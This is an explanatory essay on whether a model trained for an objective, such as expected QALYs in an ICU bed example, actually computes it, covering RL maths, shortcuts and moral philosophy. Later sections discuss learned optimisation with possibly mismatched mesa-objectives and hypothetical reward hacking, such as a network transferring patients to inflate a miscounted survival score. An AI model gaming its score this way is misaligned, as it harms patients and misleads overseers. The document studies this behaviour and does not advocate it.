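# Whether a Trained Model Computes Its Training Objective When It Decides

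## What is a training objective, and where is it used?

A training objective is the quantity that a developer tries to maximize or minimize when training a machine-learning model. It might be the share of games won for a chess program, or the number of patients who survive for a medical system. The objective shapes the model during training, but the finished model may or may not compute it when making a decision, and its developers may not know whether it does.

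### Models, parameters and scores

A model here is a mathematical function. For example, a hospital's model might take a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results as inputs and output a probability for each available treatment. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A large neural network has billions of parameters. A training process, rather than a person, sets them, and it needs a score to do so.

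When a lower score is better, developers call the score a loss. A typical loss measures how far a prediction fell from the right answer. When a higher score is better and the score follows from an action, they call it a reward. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that train on rewards. In the *Introduction* to their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto distinguish the reward from the policy, which is the rule that maps a situation to an action, and from the value function, which gives the total reward to expect from a situation onwards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also distinguishes reward, which measures current performance, from value, which measures performance over the long run. For example, a patient in the first hour on a ventilator may be doing badly but still be in a high-value state, because recovery often follows.

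In symbols, if the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the value of a situation is the average, over everything that might happen, of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody can observe this average directly. What a model holds is a value estimate, a prediction that may be wrong.

### Deaths, life-years and QALYs

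Medical developers can choose among several outcomes. Mortality counts deaths within some period, such as a hospital stay or 90 days, and ignores how long survivors live afterwards. Life-years count how long people live, and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) also weight each year by the person's health. In a 2026 briefing, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains that one year in full health equals one QALY, as do two years at 50% of full health. The weights usually come from a questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A formula based on the public's valuations turns the answers into a number, with 1 for full health, 0 for a state equivalent to death and negative numbers for anything worse. In POST's example, a woman who would have lived three years at 0.61 lives five years at 0.97 after treatment, which raises her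 total from 1.83 QALYs to 4.85, a gain of 3.02.

The single number rests on large assumptions. Broome (1993) points out in *Qalys* that adding up years in this way treats the value of one year's health as independent of the health in every other year. The weights also depend on how researchers ask for them. Broome imagines Amanda, who thinks ten years in a certain state of illness are exactly as good as five healthy years, which gives a weight of 0.5. But Amanda dislikes gambling with her life, and would swap those ten years for a gamble between ten healthy years and immediate death only if the chance of living were at least 0.71. A researcher who used the gamble to set the weight would get 0.71 for the same illness.

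### One bed, two patients

Suppose an intensive-care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it, and a developer has trained a system to maximise expected quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) gained.

| | Survival with the bed | Survival without | QALYs if the patient survives | Expected gain from the bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 8 | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 |
| Patient B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.4 × 4.8 = 1.92 |

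Under this objective, the bed goes to B. Patient A is more likely to survive and has better prospects afterwards, but A will probably survive without the bed. The bed would raise B's chance of survival twice as much as A's, which outweighs B's poorer prospects.

It doesn't outweigh them by much. If B's 4.8 QALYs represent eight years at a weight of 0.6, then a weight of 0.5 would make survival worth 4 QALYs and the gain 1.6, which ties with A, so the choice of questionnaire could determine who gets the bed.

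### One training step

Suppose the developer is just starting to train the system and has a computer simulation of the ward to train it in. Weisenthal (2025) notes in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* that learning by trial and error on real patients would require assigning treatments at random at scale, and that the main barrier to this is ethical.

First, the untrained network takes in the data on both patients and gives each a probability of 0.5. The simulation then draws one of them, say B, as the model's choice.

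Then the simulation plays out what happens and scores it by the total QALYs that the two patients go on to live. On average, this score ranks the choices in the same order as the expected gain does. The patients' combined total would average 6.08 QALYs with no bed, 7.68 if A gets the bed, and 8 if B gets it. In this run both happen to survive, and the score is 12.8.

Last, the parameters change. A score of 12.8 is well above the average for this ward, so the training algorithm nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the same choice more probable in similar situations. If the system also keeps a value estimate, that moves too. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives the standard rule, which for a one-step problem like this comes down to

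new estimate = old estimate + η × (score − old estimate)

where η is a small step size. With an old estimate of 7 and η at 0.01, a score of 12.8 moves the estimate to 7.058.

The model learns very little from a single step. Scores in this ward vary between 0, when both patients die, and 12.8, when both live, while the real advantage of choosing B is only 0.32. It takes a great many runs to distinguish that difference from noise.

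### Where the score goes after training

In the step above, the training algorithm used the number 12.8 to alter the parameters. The number was never an input to the network. In Murphy's diagrams, the policy turns the current situation into an action, and a separate learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters on a slower timescale. Sutton and Barto's *Introduction* describes the reward as the main basis for altering the policy, and adds that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour.

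Once the developer freezes the parameters, the system can run without a score. On a real ward it has to, because nobody knows at the moment of choice which patients will live. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, note that engineers who train robots to fold clothes or open doors may need thermal cameras and motion sensors to calculate the reward. With an ordinary single reward, they can remove this equipment after training and the robot will keep working. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (2020) describes a method that continues to adjust a model after release, but has to use a different signal because the reward is no longer available.

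Vamplew and Foale's note is mainly about an exception, where a policy needs a record of its past rewards even after learning has stopped. Suppose an agent has two goals, and the value of an outcome is the smaller of the two reward totals. The first step adds 4 to one total at random, and at the second step the agent chooses which total gets another 4. An agent with a record of the first reward picks the other goal and always scores 4, while an agent without one guesses wrong half the time and averages 2. Keeping such a record is still very different from calculating future rewards.

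A trained model can also use a prediction of the score instead of the score itself. In the value-based methods that Murphy describes, the model estimates a value for each action, and the system takes the action with the highest estimate. In policy-based methods, the network produces the action probabilities directly. Many of these methods also train a second network, called a critic, to estimate values, but the critic is there to stabilize training, and the finished policy can act without it. Two systems trained on the same reward can therefore differ in whether they choose actions using an explicit prediction of that reward.

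### Training on outcomes and training to imitate

Some medical models are trained to imitate clinicians rather than to improve patient outcomes. Weisenthal illustrates the difference with statins, which lower cholesterol. Training on outcomes means looking for the policy with the highest expected utility for the patient, where utility accounts for heart attacks, strokes, side effects and how much the patient minds each of them. Training to imitate means looking for the policy whose choices differ least from those clinicians made, without considering utility. If the doctors in a community prescribe statins based on cholesterol readings alone, a perfect imitator will do the same, regardless of how the patients fare.

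From outside, the two kinds of system can look alike, since good clinicians often do what is best for survival. The records differ, though. The developers of *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment*, a system for choosing treatment for a stomach infection, trained it on recorded treatments together with whether each one succeeded. An imitator would have needed only the treatments. (The system is still under development and is not certified for clinical use.)

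Developers often combine the two by rewarding good outcomes and subtracting a penalty for straying from what clinicians do. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, used both on 36,570 hospital stays. They estimated the clinicians' policy by averaging the decisions made for patients in similar condition, then trained a second policy to improve survival while discouraging actions that clinicians rarely took. "Trained to reduce mortality" therefore describes the second policy only in part. Chatbots also have mixed objectives. According to Weisenthal, their developers train them first to imitate human text and then to satisfy users, and neither objective is the patient's health.

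### Three gaps

A hospital that installs a system "trained to maximise QALYs" can be wrong about it in three different places.

One gap is between the intended goal and the stated objective. QALYs measure benefit, and as Broome says, benefit isn't all that matters in medicine. Treating the young usually produces more QALYs than treating the old, because the young have longer to benefit, but a policy of favouring them may be unfair. According to POST, since 2022 the public body that decides which treatments the National Health Service funds in England has multiplied gains for the most severely ill by 1.7, so a gain of 3.02 QALYs counts as 5.13. A system that perfectly maximised unweighted QALYs would still miss whatever the multiplier is meant to protect.

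The stated objective can also differ from the training signal, which is the number the training process receives. Lee and colleagues wanted to reduce deaths, so they gave 100 points for a patient discharged alive and minus 100 for one who died, at the end of the stay or on the eighth day, with a discount of 1% a day. They say this only "roughly corresponds" to minimising mortality. For instance, because of the discount, an early discharge scores slightly higher than a late one.

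Sepsis research shows how far a training signal can be from the stated objective. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a review, describes systems with similar aims but quite different training signals: death within 90 days in one, an organ failure score in another, and a predicted risk of death in a third. The reason is usually noise, as in the bed example, because death comes after a long series of decisions and it's hard to tell which of them was to blame. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore trained a separate network to predict the risk of death from a patient's current readings, and rewarded each fall in the predicted risk. A treatment that lowers the prediction is rewarded whether or not the patient lives. *medR* (2026) rewards immediate physiology as a proxy for survival and uses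 death records to check that reward. Its policy trained on mortality alone earned the lowest return in both sepsis and ventilation tasks. These substitutions may well be good engineering, but they mean the policy is no longer trained on the stated objective itself.

Whether a model computes its training objective is a question about the remaining gap, the one between the training signal and what the model computes when it decides. If the trained system gives the bed to B, it may have estimated four survival probabilities, weighted them by QALYs and compared the gains. It may instead have followed a simpler rule that happened to agree with that calculation throughout training. Training favors parameters that earn good scores, and the score doesn't depend on how the network reached its choice.

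The difference between a model's stated objective and its training signal is often easy to miss. In *Optimal treatment recommendations for diabetes patients using the Markov decision process*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2021) state that their model maximises a patient's expected discounted quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Their reward formula takes the amount someone would pay for a year in perfect health, scales it down for complications and other burdens, and subtracts the cost of the medication. None of the model's 72 patient states is death, so the formula measures the quality of a year but not how many years the patient will live. Suppose a doctor notices such a system recommending a cheap drug where a more expensive one would bring slightly more QALYs. A system that calculated its training signal perfectly could make the same recommendation, because the signal includes the drug's cost.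 The recommendation alone therefore wouldn't show that the system had learned some cruder habit instead of working out QALYs when it chooses.

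## What would it mean for a decision to compute the objective?

When a system gives the intensive-care bed to patient B, it makes the choice that maximises expected QALYs. It could reach that choice in at least five ways, which differ in how much of the QALY calculation it does when deciding. From most to least, it might calculate the gain for each patient, search through predicted outcomes, rely on an internal estimate of value, follow a rule that always ranks patients correctly, or use a shortcut that works only for familiar patients.

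### Five ways to choose patient B

The most direct way to compute the objective is to calculate each patient's gain and compare 1.92 with 1.6. Anyone who can read the program can confirm that it does this. They can also test it by changing one input. If B's QALYs fall from 4.8 to 3.9, B's gain drops to 1.56 and the bed should go to A. The survival probabilities may be wrong, or may come from a network that nobody understands, but the choice still follows from the objective. A language model that writes out the same arithmetic before it answers gives weaker evidence, because the written arithmetic may not influence the answer. An experimenter would have to alter the arithmetic and check whether the answer changes with it.

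A search uses simulated futures instead of a formula. The system simulates giving the bed to A many times, adds up the QALYs in each future, does the same for B and compares the averages. This is noisier than using the formula. With 100 simulated futures for each choice, the system would wrongly pick A about 27% of the time, and with 10,000 it almost never would. It is evidence of a search if the choices improve with more simulation and go wrong in predictable ways when someone tampers with the predicted outcomes.

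Programmers sometimes build a search around a network. *TreeBoN* (2024) describes one for language models, which grows several partial answers, scores each of them and continues from the best. The score measures how much more probable the partial answer is under a model trained on people's preferences than under the same model before that training. This search is easy to confirm because it is written in ordinary code, but a search that a network had learned to run internally would be much harder to recognise. The alignment literature, following a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on learned optimisation, calls the goal of a learned search a mesa-objective.

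A network can also estimate the gain directly from a patient's readings, without computing the survival probabilities. Suppose researchers train a probe, a small model that reads information from the network's internal activity, and it recovers numbers close to 1.92 for B and 1.6 for A. This shows that the network's activity contains the estimates, but not that the choice depends on them. If the critic used in training shares layers with the policy, those layers may contain a good estimate that the policy doesn't use. To show that the estimates cause the choice, researchers have to change an estimate and see whether the choice changes. If they lower B's estimate to 1.5 and leave everything else alone, the network should give the bed to A.

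Some rules rank every patient correctly without any such estimate. Imagine a ward where every survivor gains 5 QALYs and each patient has a severity score u between 0 and 1. A patient's chance of survival is 1 − u with the bed and (1 − u)² without it. The expected gain from the bed is then

5 × [(1 − u) − (1 − u)²] = 5 × [¼ − (u − ½)²]

which is greatest at a severity of 0.5 and falls away evenly on both sides. The rule "choose the patient whose severity is closest to 0.5" therefore always agrees with the objective in this ward. Between patients at 0.6 and 0.2 it picks the first, whose gain is 1.2 QALYs against 0.8. The rule contains no survival probabilities and no QALYs.

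Researchers couldn't distinguish this rule from a full calculation by testing choices made in that ward. They would have to look inside the system or change the ward. Suppose a new drug doubles the QALYs that mild cases gain, so that the patient at 0.2 now stands to gain 1.6. Once it has the new figure, a system that calculates gains will switch to that patient, but a system that follows the severity rule won't.

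The severity rule's choices don't change when the facts behind the gain change, which is what matters in practice to someone deciding whether to rely on the system. One could still argue that the rule implicitly represents the gain, because the distance from 0.5 rises and falls exactly with it. Whether that counts as representing the gain is partly a matter of definition.

### The shortcut and patient C

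The weakest way to reach the right choice is to use a shortcut, a simpler rule that agrees with the objective only on familiar cases. In the bed example, one shortcut is to choose whoever is least likely to survive without the bed. Like the objective, this rule picks B, whose chance of surviving without the bed is 0.1, over A, whose chance is 0.7.

Now a third patient, C, arrives, who will probably die with or without the bed.

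| | Survival with the bed | Survival without | QALYs if the patient survives | Expected gain from the bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Patient B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 1.92 |
| Patient C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 4.8 | 0.48 |

If the choice is between A and C, the shortcut gives the bed to C, although giving it to A would score 1.12 expected QALYs higher on the objective. This happens because the shortcut ranks patients by how badly they will do without the bed, not by how much the bed would help them. For patients like A and B, the one who will do worse without the bed is also the one it would help more.

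The choice between A and C is a separating case, meaning one where the objective and the shortcut give different answers. A system that reliably picks C there isn't maximising expected QALYs, however well it has done on other patients. But picking A doesn't show that a system calculates QALYs, because a separating case rules out only the shortcuts that get it wrong. For example, the rule "choose the patient whose chance of survival rises the most" correctly picks B over A (0.4 against 0.2) and A over C (0.2 against 0.1). A tester can exclude this rule with a case that depends on QALYs, such as the version of B with only 3.9, where A becomes the right choice under the objective but the rule still picks B.

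Whether a rule is a shortcut also depends on which patients the system is used for. The severity rule always gives the right answer in its own ward, but it becomes a shortcut if survivors differ in their QALYs. If doctors never send patients like C to intensive care, "least likely to survive without the bed" may give the right answer every time. It would also pass every test based on that hospital's records.

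### Why a correct choice needs only the ranking

To choose correctly between A and B, a system only needs to rank B first; it doesn't need to know that the gains are 1.92 and 1.6. If it doubled each gain and added 3, it would get 6.84 and 6.2 and make the same choice. It would also choose correctly if it used no numbers and had learned only that patients like B go before patients like A.

Learning the ranking can be much easier than learning the values. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) advises people with limited data not to solve a more general problem as an intermediate step. His example is sorting cases into two groups when the measurements in each group follow a bell-shaped distribution. The general approach estimates both distributions in full and derives a rule from them. With n measurements per case, this rule has n(n + 3)/2 coefficients, and deriving it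 requires inverting tables of how the measurements vary together, which magnifies any error in the tables. A simple linear rule requires estimating only n parameters. With 20 measurements, the general rule has 230 coefficients, while the linear rule has 20 parameters. Vapnik reports that the general rule seldom succeeds in practice when there are many measurements, and that the statistician Ronald Fisher recommended the linear rule even for groups where it isn't theoretically the best.

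In *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999), Vapnik mentions a more radical version, which uses the training cases to predict the answers for particular new cases directly, without estimating a general function.

This advice is for people who design learning methods, and it doesn't establish what any given network has learned. But it explains why good choices are weak evidence that a system computes the objective, since the system can make them by solving an easier problem.

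Some training methods even remove the absolute scores before updating the model's parameters. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a common one for language models. The method samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, scores of 1.92 and 1.6 become +1 and −1, as do scores of 100 and 0. Such training gives the model information about which answers did better than the others, but very little about how good any of them was.

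For some decisions, a ranking of patients isn't enough. To decide whether to pay for a second bed, the hospital needs to know that A would gain 1.6 QALYs from it. A system that has learned only to put B ahead of A can't supply that number. A search also needs some values, because it averages over futures in which different patients survive, and averaging rankings would give too little weight to large differences.

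### Rewards with a penalty for change

So far the best policy has always been to pick the best option. That changes when developers add a penalty for straying, like the one for departing from clinicians' usual treatments. With language models, the penalty is usually for moving away from a starting policy, the model as it was before this stage of training. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × D(π, π₀)

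where π is the new policy, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the size of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, averaged over the choices that the new policy makes, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the exact solution for a single decision. The best policy gives each option y, with reward r(y), the probability

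π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rearranges the quantity to maximise into a constant minus β × D(π, π\*). Since D can't be negative, the most that any policy can do is bring it to zero, and only π\* does.

Suppose the starting policy chooses patients A and B with equal odds, and the rewards are their expected gains, 1.6 and 1.92. The best policy chooses B 96% of the time when β is 0.1, but only 58% of the time when β is 1. With β at 1, always choosing B has a penalty of 0.69, which reduces its score from 1.92 to 1.23. Tossing a coin has no penalty and scores 1.76, and the 58% policy scores slightly higher, at 1.77.

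The starting policy also matters. If it gave B the bed only 20% of the time, the best policy would choose B 26% of the time at a β of 1 and 86% of the time at a β of 0.1. So such a system can give the bed to A without having miscalculated.

A policy of this kind needs more than the ranking because the probabilities depend on the gap between the rewards, but it doesn't need the rewards themselves. Rewards of 0.32 and 0 would give the same 58%, as would 100.32 and 100. Murphy also rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the probabilities, which determine it only up to a constant. For B and A at a β of 1, the logarithm of 0.58/0.42 gives the gap of 0.32.

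*Bottom-up Policy Optimization* starts from the same penalised quantity but removes the penalty by setting β to 0. The formula divides by β, so it no longer applies, and the best policy is to choose the highest-scoring answer every time.

### From one decision to many

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice of token is a decision. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out the standard description, in which the situation at each step is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the only reward comes with the last token. The value of an early token therefore depends on what may follow it.

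Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give the multi-step version of the formula. The best policy chooses action a in situation s with probability

π\*(a | s) = exp((Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)) / β)

Q\*(s, a) is the total future reward to expect after choosing a, adjusted for the penalty, and V\*(s) is the corresponding value of the situation before the choice. The two are linked, since

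V\*(s) = β × log of the sum of exp(Q\*(s, a)/β) over all actions a

The bed decision is a one-step example. At a β of 1 and with equal starting odds, Q\* is 1.23 for B and 0.91 for A, V\* is 1.77, and exp(1.23 − 1.77) gives the same 58% as before. In a longer sequence, V\* for each situation is used to compute Q\* for the step before it, so a reward at the end affects the values all the way back to the first step.

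The mathematics behind Rafailov and colleagues' subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function*, doesn't establish that a language model works out the future reward of each token before choosing one. They point out that the outputs of any language model are optimal for some reward. A language model produces a raw score for every possible next token and then converts the scores into probabilities. One can call those scores Q\* and solve the equations backwards for a reward that would make them optimal. Under mild assumptions there is always exactly one such reward, although it may not be smooth or well behaved.

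The shortcut fits the equations as well as the objective does. A network could score each patient by the chance of dying without the bed, which is 0.9 for B and 0.3 for A. At a β of 1, it would choose B about 65% of the time, which is exactly the best policy for a reward equal to the chance of dying without the bed. Under the formula, this network is an ideal maximiser of that reward rather than of the objective, and a developer might not have wanted that.

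The formula also applies only at the optimum. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* lets the policy be any set of probabilities whatever, whereas a real network can produce only what its parameters allow, and developers stop training at some point. Even a network that did reach the optimum could do so in many ways. A table with two stored numbers, 0.58 for B and 0.42 for A, satisfies the formula as well as a system that calculates both gains. Nor do the probabilities reveal Q\* and V\* separately. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that any two of the policy, Q\* and V\* determine the third, so the policy alone gives only the difference between the other two. (Inferring rewards from behaviour has further difficulties of its own.)

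### Meeting a standard without calculating it

Whether a system is at fault for following a rule instead of calculating QALYs is similar to a question moral philosophers have long debated about utilitarianism, which in its simplest form holds that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. Critics objected that nobody can work out all the consequences of every act. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such objections fail to distinguish what makes acts right from how to make decisions. Utilitarianism can be correct as a standard of rightness even if people shouldn't use it to make decisions.

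The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts by their consequences, gives two comparisons. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but a golfer doesn't need to calculate forces to plan a shot. Similarly, a good investment is judged by its total return, but the best procedure may be to buy an index fund and stop trying to predict returns.

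Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, distinguishes objective consequentialism, the standard that judges acts by their outcomes, from subjective consequentialism, the practice of always deliberating about consequences. Someone who accepts the standard may have good reason to avoid the practice. In some emergencies, the best outcome requires acting too fast to calculate. A person with a habit of helping at once will sometimes do worse than if they had stopped to think. Railton argues that the habit can still be right, because without it they would act rightly in emergencies even less often, and nobody can develop a habit that applies only when speed is best.

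Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, says to judge whether a rule is good enough by weighing the good and bad effects of adopting it according to how likely each case is to come up. Suppose seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%. It's rational to keep wearing one even after hearing a vivid story about a driver who would have lived without it.

We can judge the bed shortcut in the same way. Suppose that 95 of every 100 decisions are between patients like A and B, and 5 are between patients like A and C. A perfect calculation would gain 190.4 QALYs, and the shortcut would gain 184.8, or 97% as much. A system that calculates expected gains but underestimates B's chance of survival with the bed by 0.1 would put B's gain at 1.44, give the bed to A every time and gain 160. It would do worse than the shortcut, even though it computes the objective and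 the shortcut doesn't.

This only works while the mix of patients stays the same. If half the decisions were between patients like A and C, the shortcut would gain 120 QALYs per 100 decisions, the faulty calculator would still gain 160, and a perfect calculation would gain 176.

Hare thinks simple rules are sound only if someone has selected them by thinking about their consequences. He imagines an archangel, who sees all the consequences of every option at once and needs no rules, and a "prole", who can't reason critically at all and has to get his principles from other people. Real people are between the two, relying on simple principles most of the time but able to stop and think when the principles conflict or the situation is new. On this view, a trained policy with frozen parameters is close to the prole, and its developers and the training process select its principles.

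Some philosophers question separating the standard from the procedure. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agrees that consequentialists should make most of their decisions by rules, but thinks it can be a problem to recommend rules for deciding while giving them no part in what makes an act right. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue against Railton that the separation fails for friendship. A consequentialist may never think about the general good while helping a friend, but would still give up the friendship if it stopped serving that good. Cocking and Oakley argue that this condition affects what kind of relationship it is.

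Whether or not their point about friendship succeeds, the background condition is what one would want for a hospital rule. Railton's consequentialist acts from habit and affection, but would change his way of life if he came to think it morally indefensible. A frozen policy has no such readiness to change unless its developers have built one in. If patients like C become common on the ward, the shortcut will keep giving them the bed until someone notices.

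## Does training for an objective make a model compute it?

A model trained for an objective may or may not compute that objective when it decides. Theorists disagree about whether to expect the model to calculate the objective in full or use a shortcut, partly because they mean different things by "pursuing a reward".

### What reward does to the parameters

The simplest way to train a policy on rewards is the policy-gradient method, which changes the parameters after each action by this rule:

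new θ = old θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the parameters, R is the reward and α is a small step size. π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, a, in situation s. The gradient, ∇, lists how fast the logarithm of that probability would rise as each parameter increased. The change to the parameters is proportional to the reward, and a negative reward reverses its direction.

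The smallest possible policy for the ward with one free bed has a single parameter, θ, and gives the bed to patient B with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), whatever the patients' readings. Training starts at θ = 0, where B's chance is 50% and the gradient is 0.5 after choosing B and −0.5 after choosing A. If the simulation draws B and both patients survive, the score is 12.8 QALYs. With α at 0.01, θ rises to 0.064 and B's chance to 51.6%. If the simulation draws A instead and both patients survive, the same score moves θ to −0.064.

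Over many steps this luck averages out. With average scores of 8 QALYs for choosing B and 7.68 for choosing A, the average first step is

0.01 × (½ × 8 × ½ − ½ × 7.68 × ½) = 0.0008

in B's favour. The average step shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, and B's chance reaches 90% after roughly 4,150 steps.

By then θ is about 2.2, and that number is the whole policy. To make a decision, the system calculates 1/(1 + e^−2.2), gets 0.90 and uses that probability to make a random draw. The reward R appears in the rule for changing θ but not in the rule for choosing a patient, so the policy doesn't compute QALYs even though the developer trained it to maximise them.

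A model with only one parameter can't learn anything more sophisticated. A large network that takes in each patient's readings could learn to estimate how much the patient would gain from the bed, and the same update would strengthen that estimate if it led to better choices. The formula shows how reward changes a model, but not what kind of model results.

### When a network might learn to search

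Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a network that runs a search of its own. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. By this definition a bottle cap isn't an optimiser, even though it keeps water in very well, because it runs no search. Its shape is the result of a person's search for a good design.

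The definition separates two things that people might mean by a model's goal. The learned objective, or mesa-objective, is the objective of a network's internal search, and the behavioural objective is the one that best fits the network's choices as seen from outside. Every system has a behavioural objective, even if it is as useless as a bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but only a system that searches has a learned one. Once training ends, Hubinger and colleagues write, a model's output "no longer depends on the base objective", their name for the training objective. If the network searches, its choices follow from whatever objective it learned. Pursuing that objective scored well in training, but nothing ensures that it matches the training objective afterwards.

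Their main argument for expecting search is that it copes well with variety. They measure the work of finding a good action in bits, where one bit halves the remaining options. Suppose training can do P bits of work in total, and that producing a network capable of x bits of search costs f(x) of them. The rest goes into tuning ready-made responses. If there are N kinds of situation and each needs a different response, the tuning has to be split between them, while the network can devote its whole search to whichever situation it is in. Each situation then gets

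(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of work. For illustration, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be x². With 2 kinds of situation, the best network does 1 bit of search and relies on tuning for the other 499.5. With 10 kinds, it does 5 bits of search out of 102.5. With 100 kinds, it pays to put everything into search, which provides about 32 bits, whereas tuning alone would provide 10. By this reasoning a system that sees a few standard types of patient has little use for search, and one that meets new combinations of illness every day has more.

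Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and their other conditions are also hypotheses. A preference for short descriptions should favour search, because a general method for finding paths takes fewer instructions than a list of every turn in a long maze. Memory and a large network should help too, since a search has to store intermediate results. Penalising computation time should work against it. So should a hand-written search, like the tree search that programmers add to systems for Go and chess, because the network then has less to gain from learning its own. (Researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside a chess network that plays without such a search.)

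Even a network that searches may have learned the wrong objective. Suppose a developer trains a system to reach doors in mazes where every door is red and nothing else is. A system that learned to reach red things would score the same in training as one that learned to reach doors. The two would behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

Substitutes like this can also save computation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. It would see a reason to avoid stubbing its toe only after working out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child born disliking pain needs much less computation to reach the same decision. Similarly, a treatment network might search for ways to keep blood pressure steady, because predicting the effect on life-years would take further computation.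 A limit on computation time could therefore make a network less likely to search, and more likely to aim at a substitute if it does.

### Is reward a goal at all?

Since 2022, some alignment researchers have argued that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and that it's a mistake to think of reward as a goal that training passes on to the model. In their view, if a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens computations such as "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up". It doesn't strengthen computations about the button, because the robot has none at that stage. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no particular reason to press it.

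Proponents of this view conclude that a trained system won't mainly pursue its reward. They also argue that developers shouldn't read a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is, because its role is to determine which computations training strengthens. They first made these claims about reinforcement learning in general, but later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a separate model to predict the results of actions.

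The argument is a good answer to the common inference that a system selected for high reward must be trying to get high reward. Selection just as strongly favours anything else that goes along with reward, such as reaching red things in the mazes with red doors. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people don't choose their meals by estimating how the choice will affect their number of descendants.

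But someone could accept this whole argument and still expect a treatment network to compute QALYs, because the argument's proponents use "pursuing reward" to mean preferring the score to the thing it measures. A hospital system that pursued reward in this sense would choose a falsified record of survival over a living patient. A system that estimated each patient's real QALYs and chose the larger gain would be computing its stated objective without pursuing reward.

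Critics reply that training keeps favouring whatever scores higher. Suppose the ward simulation wrongly counts every patient transferred to another hospital as a survivor. A network that tries to save patients will miss those points, while one that predicts the score will start transferring patients. With enough training, the second should replace the first. A network can keep pursuing the task instead of the score only if it never encounters a case in training where the two differ.

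Proponents answer that no real system tries everything. Some learning methods are proven to reach the best policy, but the proofs assume that the system tries every action in every situation, and a robot that did so would soon destroy itself. This is a fair objection to relying on the proofs, but it has less force in a computer simulation, where a system can make millions of fatal mistakes without being damaged.

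Another reply is that a simple training method can produce a model that is not simple. Suppose a policy-gradient method trains a network without memory to choose between two levers, where the left always pays out 80% of the time and the right 20%. The network will learn to pull left. If we then freeze its parameters and swap the payout rates, it will keep pulling left indefinitely.

Now suppose the levers have a 1% chance of swapping after each pull, and the network has a memory and receives its recent choices and payouts as inputs. The best policy tracks the probability that the levers have swapped. After a long run of payouts, that probability is about 1%. One failure raises it to 6%, a second to 21% and a third to 51%, and the best policy is then to change levers. A network that learned this calculation would adapt to a swap with its parameters frozen. It would choose by expected payout,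 even though nothing in its training method refers to levers or swaps.

Changing levers after three failures doesn't show that the network has learned the calculation, however, because it might just follow the rule "change after three failures in a row". The calculation and the rule lead to different choices after two failures, a payout and two more failures. The chance of a swap is then 56%, so a network that does the calculation changes levers, while one that follows the rule stays until it fails once more.

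Whether training leads to a calculation therefore depends on the network, the task and the length of training, none of which the phrase "trained to maximise reward" specifies. A network without memory can't learn to keep track of the levers from its inputs, however long it trains. A network with memory doesn't need to learn this if the levers never swap. Even if the network has memory and the levers do swap, it may have learned only to pull left if training stops early.

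### Does broad competence require prediction?

The lever example suggests that a system that does well in enough different circumstances must be predicting something. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as "reach this state, then that one", and chooses actions to achieve it. They show that if the agent does well enough on long sequences of such goals, anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves.

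*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines a world model as a set of approximate probabilities for what happens after each action in each state. It notes that other researchers also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators.

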